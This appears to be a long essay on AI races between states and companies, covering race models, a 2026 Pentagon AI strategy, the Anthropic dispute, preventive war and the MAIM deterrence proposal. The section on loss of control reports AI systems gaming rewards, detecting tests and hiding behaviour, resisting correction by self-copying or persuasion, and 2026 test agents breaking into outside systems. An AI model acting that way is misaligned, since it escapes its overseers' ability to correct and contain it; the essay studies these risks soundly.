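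This weakens the most popular American reason for racing, to keep the world safe for democracy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman agree that a world under a democratic United States would be better than one under China or Russia. But they point out that a system able to overpower foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it the same advantage over other Americans. Elections and courts might survive if those people chose to obey them. A race leaves little time to build stronger safeguards, and the secrecy it requires keeps the public from taking part.

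To make such a coup harder, Forethought suggests that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, let no single person command enough of it to seize power, and require it to refuse illegal orders. A general in a hurry may see each of these safeguards as a handicap. Systems from different suppliers have to work together, and a robot that may refuse an order adds another way for an operation to fail. These objections will seem stronger when the rival seems more hostile.

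Hostility also affects what the winners do with their power. Tomasik thought that conflict between states made governments more likely to use AI and robots for totalitarian purposes and less willing to consider an enemy's wishes. Even an honest vote among the winner's own citizens would exclude about 96 percent of humanity if the winner was the United States, and about 83 percent if it was China. A small group that had seized power would exclude nearly everyone, including most of the people who had supported it in the race.

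Winners have sometimes treated hated enemies generously. Americans fought Japan with intense racial hatred, and in a 1944 Gallup poll 13 percent of them wanted to kill all Japanese people. Yet the occupation gave Japanese women the vote, and the United States later helped rebuild Japan's economy, partly because it needed an ally against the Soviet Union and communist China. A ruler with a decisive strategic advantage would have no rivals left and so would lack this reason to be generous.

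## How rivalry weakens safety and risks loss of control

Whether generous or cruel, the winners of an AI race can rule only if their AI obeys them. Premise 4 of Tomasik's argument is that rivals who think the winner takes everything will take risks with safety to come first. Later authors have changed the assumptions of the model he relied on, and some of its results do not hold under the new assumptions.

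### Why a leader cuts corners

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's s is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

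Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety of s, the follower can win with any safety below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth almost s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower will overtake if

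s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. If it took more care, the follower would overtake it by reducing its own safety. Taking less care would add risk without any benefit.

In one example, enmity is 0.4 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, a lead the follower could wipe out by dropping a fifth of all possible precautions. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win with a level just under 0.6. Winning would be worth almost 0.6 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only (1 − 0.4) × 0.8, or 0.48, so the follower would choose to win. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.5, where the follower gets 0.3 whether it wins or lets the leader win. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent. The table gives the chance of disaster in other cases.

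| Lead | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The leader finishes first in all nine cases, as it would if both teams took full precautions. Its AI would then certainly work, and the follower would also be better off unless its enmity was 1. Rivalry therefore changes the risk but not the winner. The leader cannot remove that risk by itself, because if it took full precautions, the follower would have a reason to overtake it.

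Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain that enmity in this model depends on both hatred and how much power the technology confers. A government racing a bitter enemy to build a slightly better fighter jet has little reason to cut corners, because coming second would do it little harm. If the same government believes that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, its enmity will be high even towards a rival that it merely distrusts. Premises 2 and 3 therefore both support premise 4.

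### More teams and more information

Teams rarely know exactly how far ahead they are. Armstrong and colleagues therefore let each team's capability vary at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and averaged the risk over all possible races. When μ is large, differences in capability are large compared with what a team can gain by neglecting safety.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), and if μ/(en) is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer and give the following chances of disaster.

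| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 42% |

Extra teams nearly always add danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 10, going from two teams to five then cuts the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result for the AI industry that fits the general rule that more competitors add danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

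Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams to reduce their number. A government could do this by nationalising its AI companies, but the merger might raise the enmity between the remaining teams. If every team's capability is known and μ is 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 have a 60 percent chance of disaster, while two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 67 percent chance. Tomasik thought that two governments could be easier to restrain than a dozen companies, but in this model that depends on the enmity between the governments.

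The results on information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because no team knows that it is close enough to a rival for a small cut in safety to matter. They also concluded that teams knowing each other's capability is more dangerous than each knowing only its own. They note an exception, shown in the last column of the table. When enmity and μ are both low, knowing each other's capability is safer, because many teams find out that they are too far apart to compete.

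They thought researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, since these researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That is no longer true of the leading companies, which constantly test their own models and each other's.

### How later models change the results

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

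exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A score advantage of 0.2 wins 55 percent of races when m is 1, 77 percent when it is 6, and 88 percent when it is 10. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Luck usually makes a race safer, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. It also weakens the warning that a race becomes more dangerous when states can see each other's capability. In one simulation, this openness raised the risk only in more decisive races, with m above about 6, and reduced it in less decisive ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's experiments can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. Both states then take less care, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This version probably fits AI companies better,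 because they test powerful models long before anyone has won.

The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer in support vary in strength. Their best case is the Space Race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Americans learned that they were behind, but not far behind. That December the United States tried to launch a satellite on a Vanguard rocket that was still in testing, and the rocket exploded on the pad in front of television cameras. South Africa is a weaker case. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race, but its neighbours could hardly have built such weapons anyway.

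Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would finish a bomb, and the government began spending enormous sums. That summer the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was very unlikely, but some physicists worried until the first test in July 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues think people were willing to go ahead partly because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had surrendered ten weeks before the test.

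A race in the 2013 model ends after a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, or deploy either a powerful version or a weaker, safer one.

Between hostile states, a larger lead is not always safer. A state slightly behind a hated rival may have no hope of winning unless it deploys a system it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same power from a system it understands better, so a tie can be safer than a narrow lead. The race is often safest when the follower is so far behind that it gives up. If the states are less hostile, the follower waits, and the danger rises when it draws level. Whether China is desperate or patient as a follower depends on what its leaders think they would lose by coming second.

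Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states can hold back and later use a weaker version if the most powerful one has slightly more than a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. If that chance falls to just under 17 percent, both states use the most powerful version at every opportunity, and the total risk rises. Better alignment could have this effect if it made a dangerous system seem just safe enough to use. The problem is smaller when enmity is high, because states may already be using the most powerful version, in which case any safety improvement helps.

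None of these three models has a case where more enmity makes a race safer. Their results differ on leads, secrecy and even the value of safety research, so Tomasik can rely most on their finding about hostility.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by modelling competitors that respond to each other. Two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They race if this risk is low, but if it is high, self-interest alone can lead them to keep pace with safety research. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

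However, the risk has to be very high for firms to hold back. Suppose profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both firms raced, and safety research advances at half their top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research would reduce that growth by 10 percentage points. In the simplest version of the model, the firms would race unless the risk of disaster was more than about 10 percent a year. At 5 percent a year, they would race even though the chance of disaster within ten years would be about 40 percent. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to other people. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

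*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a model in which players race however large the catastrophe would be. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's result. A state that is sure its rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway faces the same disaster whether or not it holds back, so the size of the disaster gives it no reason to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, holding back can work because the rival sees it and may do the same. They also found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone notices. Slowing down then depends on openness, which Armstrong and colleagues feared.

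### Keeping safety research secret

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave another reason to expect a race to be less safe: competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that they would not share what they learned about making it more capable either, so secrecy would slow AI development as well as make it less safe. He was unsure which effect would be larger.

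If secrecy slowed AI research and safety research equally, AI would reach each dangerous level later, but safety research would also take longer to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a system stays dangerous as long as it is ahead of safety research, even if nobody improves it further. On that assumption, the delay is worth less than it seems.

Knowledge of how to build better models also spreads more easily than knowledge of how to make them safe. A company that releases a better model shows its rivals what is possible and gives them something to imitate. Its methods for testing the model for hidden behaviour stay inside the company unless someone publishes them. But companies give away little advantage by publishing safety research, and several do. Bostrom's worry would be much more serious if governments took over the work and classified all of it, as the United States did at Los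 Alamos.

Rivals might also trade knowledge. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research in return. This can work where money would not, because a leader far enough ahead would no longer fear the laggard and would stop paying, whereas shared knowledge leaves the laggard able to rejoin the race. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

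### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." His orders included the following.

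- The armed forces must be able to use the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and this is to be a primary criterion in choosing suppliers.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not written into law. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles.
- Officials must weigh risks as if the country were at war.
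- Within 180 days, new contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use".
- A project called Agent Network will develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks.

Hegseth also asked for monthly figures on how quickly the main projects deploy AI. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use each system and how much it helps their missions. An official who delays a system for three months to test it will therefore look worse on deployment speed, and may never get credit for any accident the testing prevented.

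He did not define "imperfect alignment". He may have meant it in the AI researchers' sense, but in an office memo the phrase could also mean that departments have not all agreed on a plan. Either way, he was telling officials to check less so they could move faster. He may be right that some delay is dangerous, because an army with year-old software could lose soldiers to an enemy with better software, and newer models are often more reliable than the ones they replace.

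The strategy fits the 2013 model only in part. Hegseth wrote that the United States already has a lead. In the model, a team that is far ahead takes full precautions, so a leader that cuts them must think that its lead is small or that losing it would be terrible. But the race in the memo is about how fast armed forces adopt AI, and most failures there, such as an error in an army's supply software, would hurt only the side responsible and not all of humanity. The memo is good evidence that a government will trade safety for speed when it sees a race, but much weaker evidence that it would do so with superintelligence.

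Commanders have their own reasons to want reliable weapons, since a drone that attacks its own side is worse than no drone. Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the major military powers had not fielded fully autonomous robotic weapons because they feared horrific mistakes, including killing civilians and escalating a conflict by accident. Even Ukraine's army still has a pilot confirm most attacks.

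Armed forces do not always act on this interest in reliability. In the Second World War, American submarine crews found that their Mark 14 torpedoes ran too deep and often failed to explode. The navy's weapons bureau at first blamed the crews, and the navy did not fix the last major fault until autumn 1943, almost two years after the country entered the war. Armed forces also tolerate far more accidents in wartime. Stafford and colleagues cite an estimate that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during that war, as the military rushed to adopt new aircraft. Hegseth's order to weigh risks as if at war calls for a similar tolerance in peacetime.

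### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" soon led to a confrontation with Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models for classified work but did not allow the military to use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 Hegseth told the company to drop these limits, and it refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

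President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the supply-chain designation under a separate law while it considered the case.

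The Pentagon had a reasonable point about who should control the armed forces, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. But its choice of punishment changed the incentives for every other developer. In the 2013 model, caution slows a team down, but here Anthropic also lost the Pentagon as a customer. Within hours of the break, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work, though it said that its agreement contained similar limits. If those limits hold, Anthropic's refusal may have helped to establish them, but if they don't, the Pentagon has shown that it can find another supplier when a company refuses its terms.

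### Companies that paused

Some developers slowed down in 2026 without any agreement with China. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said at the end of that month that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved a model planned for October because of safety concerns.

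A leader in the 2013 model would be unlikely to do this, because a rival close behind would pass it. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better, because the companies had just discovered that their AI agents were breaking out of their limits, which made the risk look higher, and could see that their competitors had similar problems. Fudenberg and Koh report that when Amodei called in September for the industry to pace its progress, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to help develop tools to do this. They also mention critics who warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

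The pauses were short and came after the incidents, so they do not show that a company would stop before anything had gone wrong. The companies also gave up fairly little progress by pausing. If AI capability doubles every four months, a developer that stops for two weeks forgoes an improvement of about 8 percent. If capability doubled every month, it would forgo about 38 percent. If AI begins to speed up its own development, developers will lose the most progress by pausing at the time when a pause is most needed.

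### From reduced safety to loss of control

An unreliable AI system is usually just a bad product. Its developers would lose control of it only if it pursued something they did not want and resisted their attempts to correct it.

Rendall and colleagues explain how the first part could happen. Developers train AI by rewarding results that stand in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Good behaviour in training also reveals little about a system's goals, since many different goals would produce it. A system whose goal is to help and one whose goal is to earn reward will act alike until they can earn it by cheating. Testing may not distinguish them, because the most advanced systems can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour.

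Developers can look for these problems, but the work is slow because they have to invent new tests, study what happens inside the model, and sometimes throw away months of training. A developer in a race can save time by releasing a system before anyone has explained a strange result. It can also train the system until the bad behaviour disappears from the tests, but this may only teach the system to hide the behaviour better. Or it can let AI do more of the research, which leaves fewer people who understand how the next system works. Developers don't have to be reckless to take these shortcuts, because saving even a week could matter if a rival is only a week behind.

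An AI could resist correction without malice or consciousness, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet, steal secrets to bargain with, or persuade people to leave it running. They think the only chance to stop it would come before it became superintelligent, and a race leaves less time to do so.

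Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, concluded that nobody could be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none. Fearon objects that superintelligence is too ill-defined to plan for. Rendall and colleagues rightly answer that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable, though this doesn't show that the danger is probable.

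In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond the limits of the test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The same year, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations by OpenAI, the research group METR and Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to obtain a reward.

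The developers regained control of these agents, which had not taken over anything. But the incidents show that two of the companies most concerned with safety had built systems they could not reliably keep within bounds. How much rivalry contributed is less clear. Some of the failures came from ordinary mistakes in setting up the tests, which an unhurried team might also have made. Hurried teams make more of these mistakes, but nobody has compared companies under different levels of pressure.

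### What access to weapons would add

A misaligned AI without weapons would have to get power over people indirectly, by deceiving them, paying them or breaking into their computers. Each attempt would give somebody a chance to notice. An AI that an army had already connected to its drones and authorised to use them could skip many of those steps.

An AI system in a military headquarters would be more dangerous if it turned against its operators than today's armed robots would be. A general-purpose system there might choose targets, route supplies and write orders for thousands of machines and soldiers. The software on a small drone does one narrow job, and the drone needs people to charge it, arm it and carry it to the front. Agent Network is an early step towards such headquarters systems. Officers who approve hundreds of its recommendations a day could find it hard to spot the few that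 serve a purpose other than the military's.

Training for war may also make alignment harder. A system that helps manage a battle has to deceive an enemy, protect itself, keep working when communications fail and gain control of resources. The same abilities would make a misaligned system difficult to stop. Its developers would have to teach it to use them against the enemy but never against its own side, and they could not fully test this without a war. Rendall and colleagues add that states will probably demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. Influence will tend to shift towards states that put more weight on gaining power.

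Switching off an AI system is also riskier when it controls a weapon. A bank that distrusts its AI can close for a day, but a general whose air defences depend on AI may have to choose between leaving a suspect system in charge and facing an attack without it. The more he fears the enemy, the stronger the evidence he will want before he turns it off.

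## Whether fear of losing the race could start a war

A government that fears losing the race can cut corners on safety to catch up, or it can attack the leading state before that state finishes. Such an attack would start a preventive war, which a state begins because it expects to be weaker later. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started preventive wars before, when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage in power.

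### Promises that a stronger state could break

War destroys lives and property that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer was the commitment problem, in which a rising state may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is strong.

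Suppose two states will divide something worth 100 after power shifts between them. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now, but would have only a 10% chance later. Fighting would reduce its payoff by 10 in either case.

- If it fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40.
- If it waits and then fights, it can expect 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0. The rising state can therefore keep everything, because its rival will gain nothing by resisting.

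Fighting now is worth 40 to the declining state and waiting is worth 0, so it attacks. If the rising state also loses 10 from fighting, it too can expect only 40, and the war destroys 20 in total. Both would do better if the rising state kept 55 and left its rival 45, but the declining state knows that after the shift the rising state could take that 45 as well.

Now suppose that war would cost the declining state 60, as a nuclear war might. Fighting is then worth −10, so the state waits, even though it will end up with nothing. Nuclear weapons can therefore deter a preventive war, but only if the stake is small enough. A government that expected the winner of an AI race to end its country's independence might value the stake at 200. Fighting would then be worth 40 again, even at a cost of 60. Belief in premise 3 therefore makes preventive war more likely, whether or not the premise is true.

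In the example, the rising state takes everything that its rival would not fight for. If instead war costs each state 10 and they share equally what they save by avoiding it, the declining state would get 10 by waiting, so it would still attack. But if its chance of winning were to fall only from 0.5 to 0.45, it would get 45 by waiting and would keep the peace. With equal sharing, a state attacks only if the fall in its prospects is worth more than the war would cost it.

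### When both sides expect to win

Fearon's other main answer was that states can disagree about who would win, because each hides information about its own forces from the other. Suppose two states are disputing something worth 100, a war would do each of them 10 worth of damage, and each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each then expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both of them 60. If the damage to each were 60, they could still settle even if both were certain of victory, because each would expect only 40 from fighting.

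AI could make such disagreements common because it is so hard to count or test. A state can usually correct a rival's overconfidence by displaying its missiles or tanks, but if it revealed a hidden way into the rival's air-defence computers, the rival would repair the flaw. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems, which would lead it to overestimate its own strength.

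### Whether arms races lead to war

If fear of a rival's growing power often causes wars, arms races should often precede them. Michael Wallace (1979) tested this on 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race, 23 (82 percent) ended in war, compared with three of the other 71 (4 percent).

Critics soon found problems with this result. Wallace counted each pair of enemies in a large war separately, so the two world wars supplied many of his cases. His arms race index multiplied the two states' rates of military growth, so a very rapid build-up by one state could count as a race even if the other had hardly responded. Paul Diehl (1983) combined related cases and required both states to arm. Of his 86 disputes between 1816 and 1970, 12 involved a mutual build-up, and three of those (25 percent) led to war. Ten of the other 74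 (14 percent) also did, so most of the wars in his sample began without an arms race.

Susan Sample (1997) tried to settle the disagreement by comparing the different measures. She found that mutual build-ups made disputes between major powers more likely to end in war, though later work found little sign of this after 1945. All three researchers started with disputes, so they missed any arms race that never led to one. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) instead identified arms races among rival states between 1816 and 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl (2011) later found the connection with war mainly in rivalries that had already lasted a long time.

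Hostility can cause both arming and war, so none of this proves that the arming caused the wars. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 pairs of bitter enemies have arms races, as do ten of 100 pairs of milder rivals. Thirty percent of the bitter pairs and 2 percent of the milder pairs go to war, whether they race or not. War then follows 26 percent of the arms races and 11 percent of the cases without one, although racing has no effect. That gap is about as large as the one Diehl found. Researchers can limit the comparison to states that are already rivals, as Gibler and his colleagues did, but some rivals are more hostile than others. A government may also arm because it has already decided to fight, as Hitler's did in the 1930s.

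This problem matters more to people who want to limit weapons than to Tomasik, who wanted to improve relations between states. If hostility causes both arms build-ups and wars, better relations would reduce both, but limiting arms might not reduce the risk of war.

### Attacking an AI project

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for the American research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI. They concluded that war was unlikely, but thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI already knows that the technology works and may be able to use it to make an attack easier, whereas a state without AGI would have to risk war on the basis of a forecast.

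The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the paper's four main variables in his newsletter *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The danger is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last.

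Clark thought that people who advise governments may make an attack more likely if they convince leaders that AI will be immensely powerful, but that keeping leaders ignorant seemed crazy too. A series of RAND exercises suggests that such beliefs affect decisions. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants who thought AGI would give the first state to develop it an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, one that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants already held these beliefs before the exercises, so the exercises cannot show how much the beliefs alone affected their decisions.

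For now, many leaders probably doubt that superintelligence is coming. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

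Fearon's logic can be used to estimate how much doubt would prevent an attack. In the earlier version, where the states share what they save by avoiding war, the declining state might be unsure whether AI will reduce its chance of winning to 0.1 or leave it at 0.5. If war costs each state 10, the declining state should attack only if it thinks the shift is more than 25 percent likely. If war costs 30, it needs to be more than 75 percent sure. If war costs more than 40, it shouldn't attack even if it is certain of the shift, unless the stake is larger.

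Doubt could disappear quickly, however. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. But by the time the evidence was that good, the leader might already be too strong to attack, and a state that attacked earlier might start a war over a threat that wasn't real.

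China may also have a better option than attacking. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, then steal what they could and use it more effectively. Bombing American laboratories would then destroy the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company.

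The rivalry could lead to war over Taiwan even if nobody attacked a laboratory. By a common estimate, Taiwan's factories make about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. American export controls may add to the danger, because the fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy, the less it would lose from a blockade that also cut off the United States. But a blockade would take effect slowly. Data centres that already had their chips would keep running, so it could not stop an American project that was within months of success. China also has older reasons for wanting Taiwan, and AI would only add to them.

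### Soviet, Chinese and Iraqi nuclear programmes

American leaders faced a similar choice after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. The Soviet arsenal was tiny but would grow, so anyone who thought war was inevitable had a reason to want it soon. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, proposed in a speech that the United States start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. Days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bases in a week. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954 his administration had formally rejected the idea. Many officials thought such a war immoral, and they also expected the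 Soviet army to overrun Western Europe if it began.

The Chinese programme was a more tempting target, because China had no bomb to retaliate with. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help to stop it, or at least accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes, sabotage and a commando raid from Taiwan. But in 1964 a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of attacking. That September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

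On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. All of the aircraft returned. The decision to attack fits Fearon's logic well. Prime Minister Menachem Begin thought an Iraqi bomb would threaten Israel's existence, so the stakes were enormous. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Iran, so attacking was likely to do Israel little harm.

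It is less clear whether the attack worked. Osirak was badly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French technicians and international inspectors were watching it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret programme to enrich uranium instead. By one account, its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack turned an uncertain effort into a determined one. Others think it caused a valuable delay, since Iraq still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme.

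A race between the United States and China resembles the Soviet case more than the Iraqi one, since both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons. An AI project is also harder to destroy than a reactor, because a company can spread its work over many data centres and keep copies of its models elsewhere. One raid would probably only delay it. Iraq hid its nuclear work better after the attack on Osirak, and an AI developer that survived an attack would have good reason to do the same.

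### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They argue that if a state tries to use superintelligence to dominate the world, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that knowing this should deter every state from trying.

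The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project, and could then secretly corrupt a training run so that engineers spent weeks looking for a fault. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the building. To keep such an attack from growing into a general war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on what each step means, build large data centres far from cities, and distinguish threatening projects from ordinary AI services. They cite as precedents Russell's call to threaten the Soviet Union and American thinking about the Chinese programme, though the United States attacked neither country.

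*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to the many critics of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will want to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, so the choice is between an orderly version of this and a chaotic one. They also think sabotage would be feasible, because the most advanced projects need huge data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and most laboratories have lax security.

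Critics doubt that a state could detect the danger in time. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would cause trouble in any race for superintelligence, and that MAIM would at least encourage states to accept inspections. IAPS agrees that American companies probably cannot stop China from following their technical progress. But when a company tightens its security to keep criminals from stealing its models, a rival government can also see less of what the company is doing, and may be quicker to attack as a result.

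Another difficulty is where to draw red lines, since a state has to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues chose an "intelligence recursion", the point at which AI does all the research on its successors. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years by most projections, and that inspections would let states set earlier limits. They add that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has shut down the American power grid.

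The comparison with the power grid makes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) look more workable than it is. Everyone would notice a national blackout, and a rival gains little from causing one in peacetime. But AI takes over research gradually, and each step is useful to the company that takes it. Two governments could honestly disagree for months about whether a company had let AI take over too much of its research.

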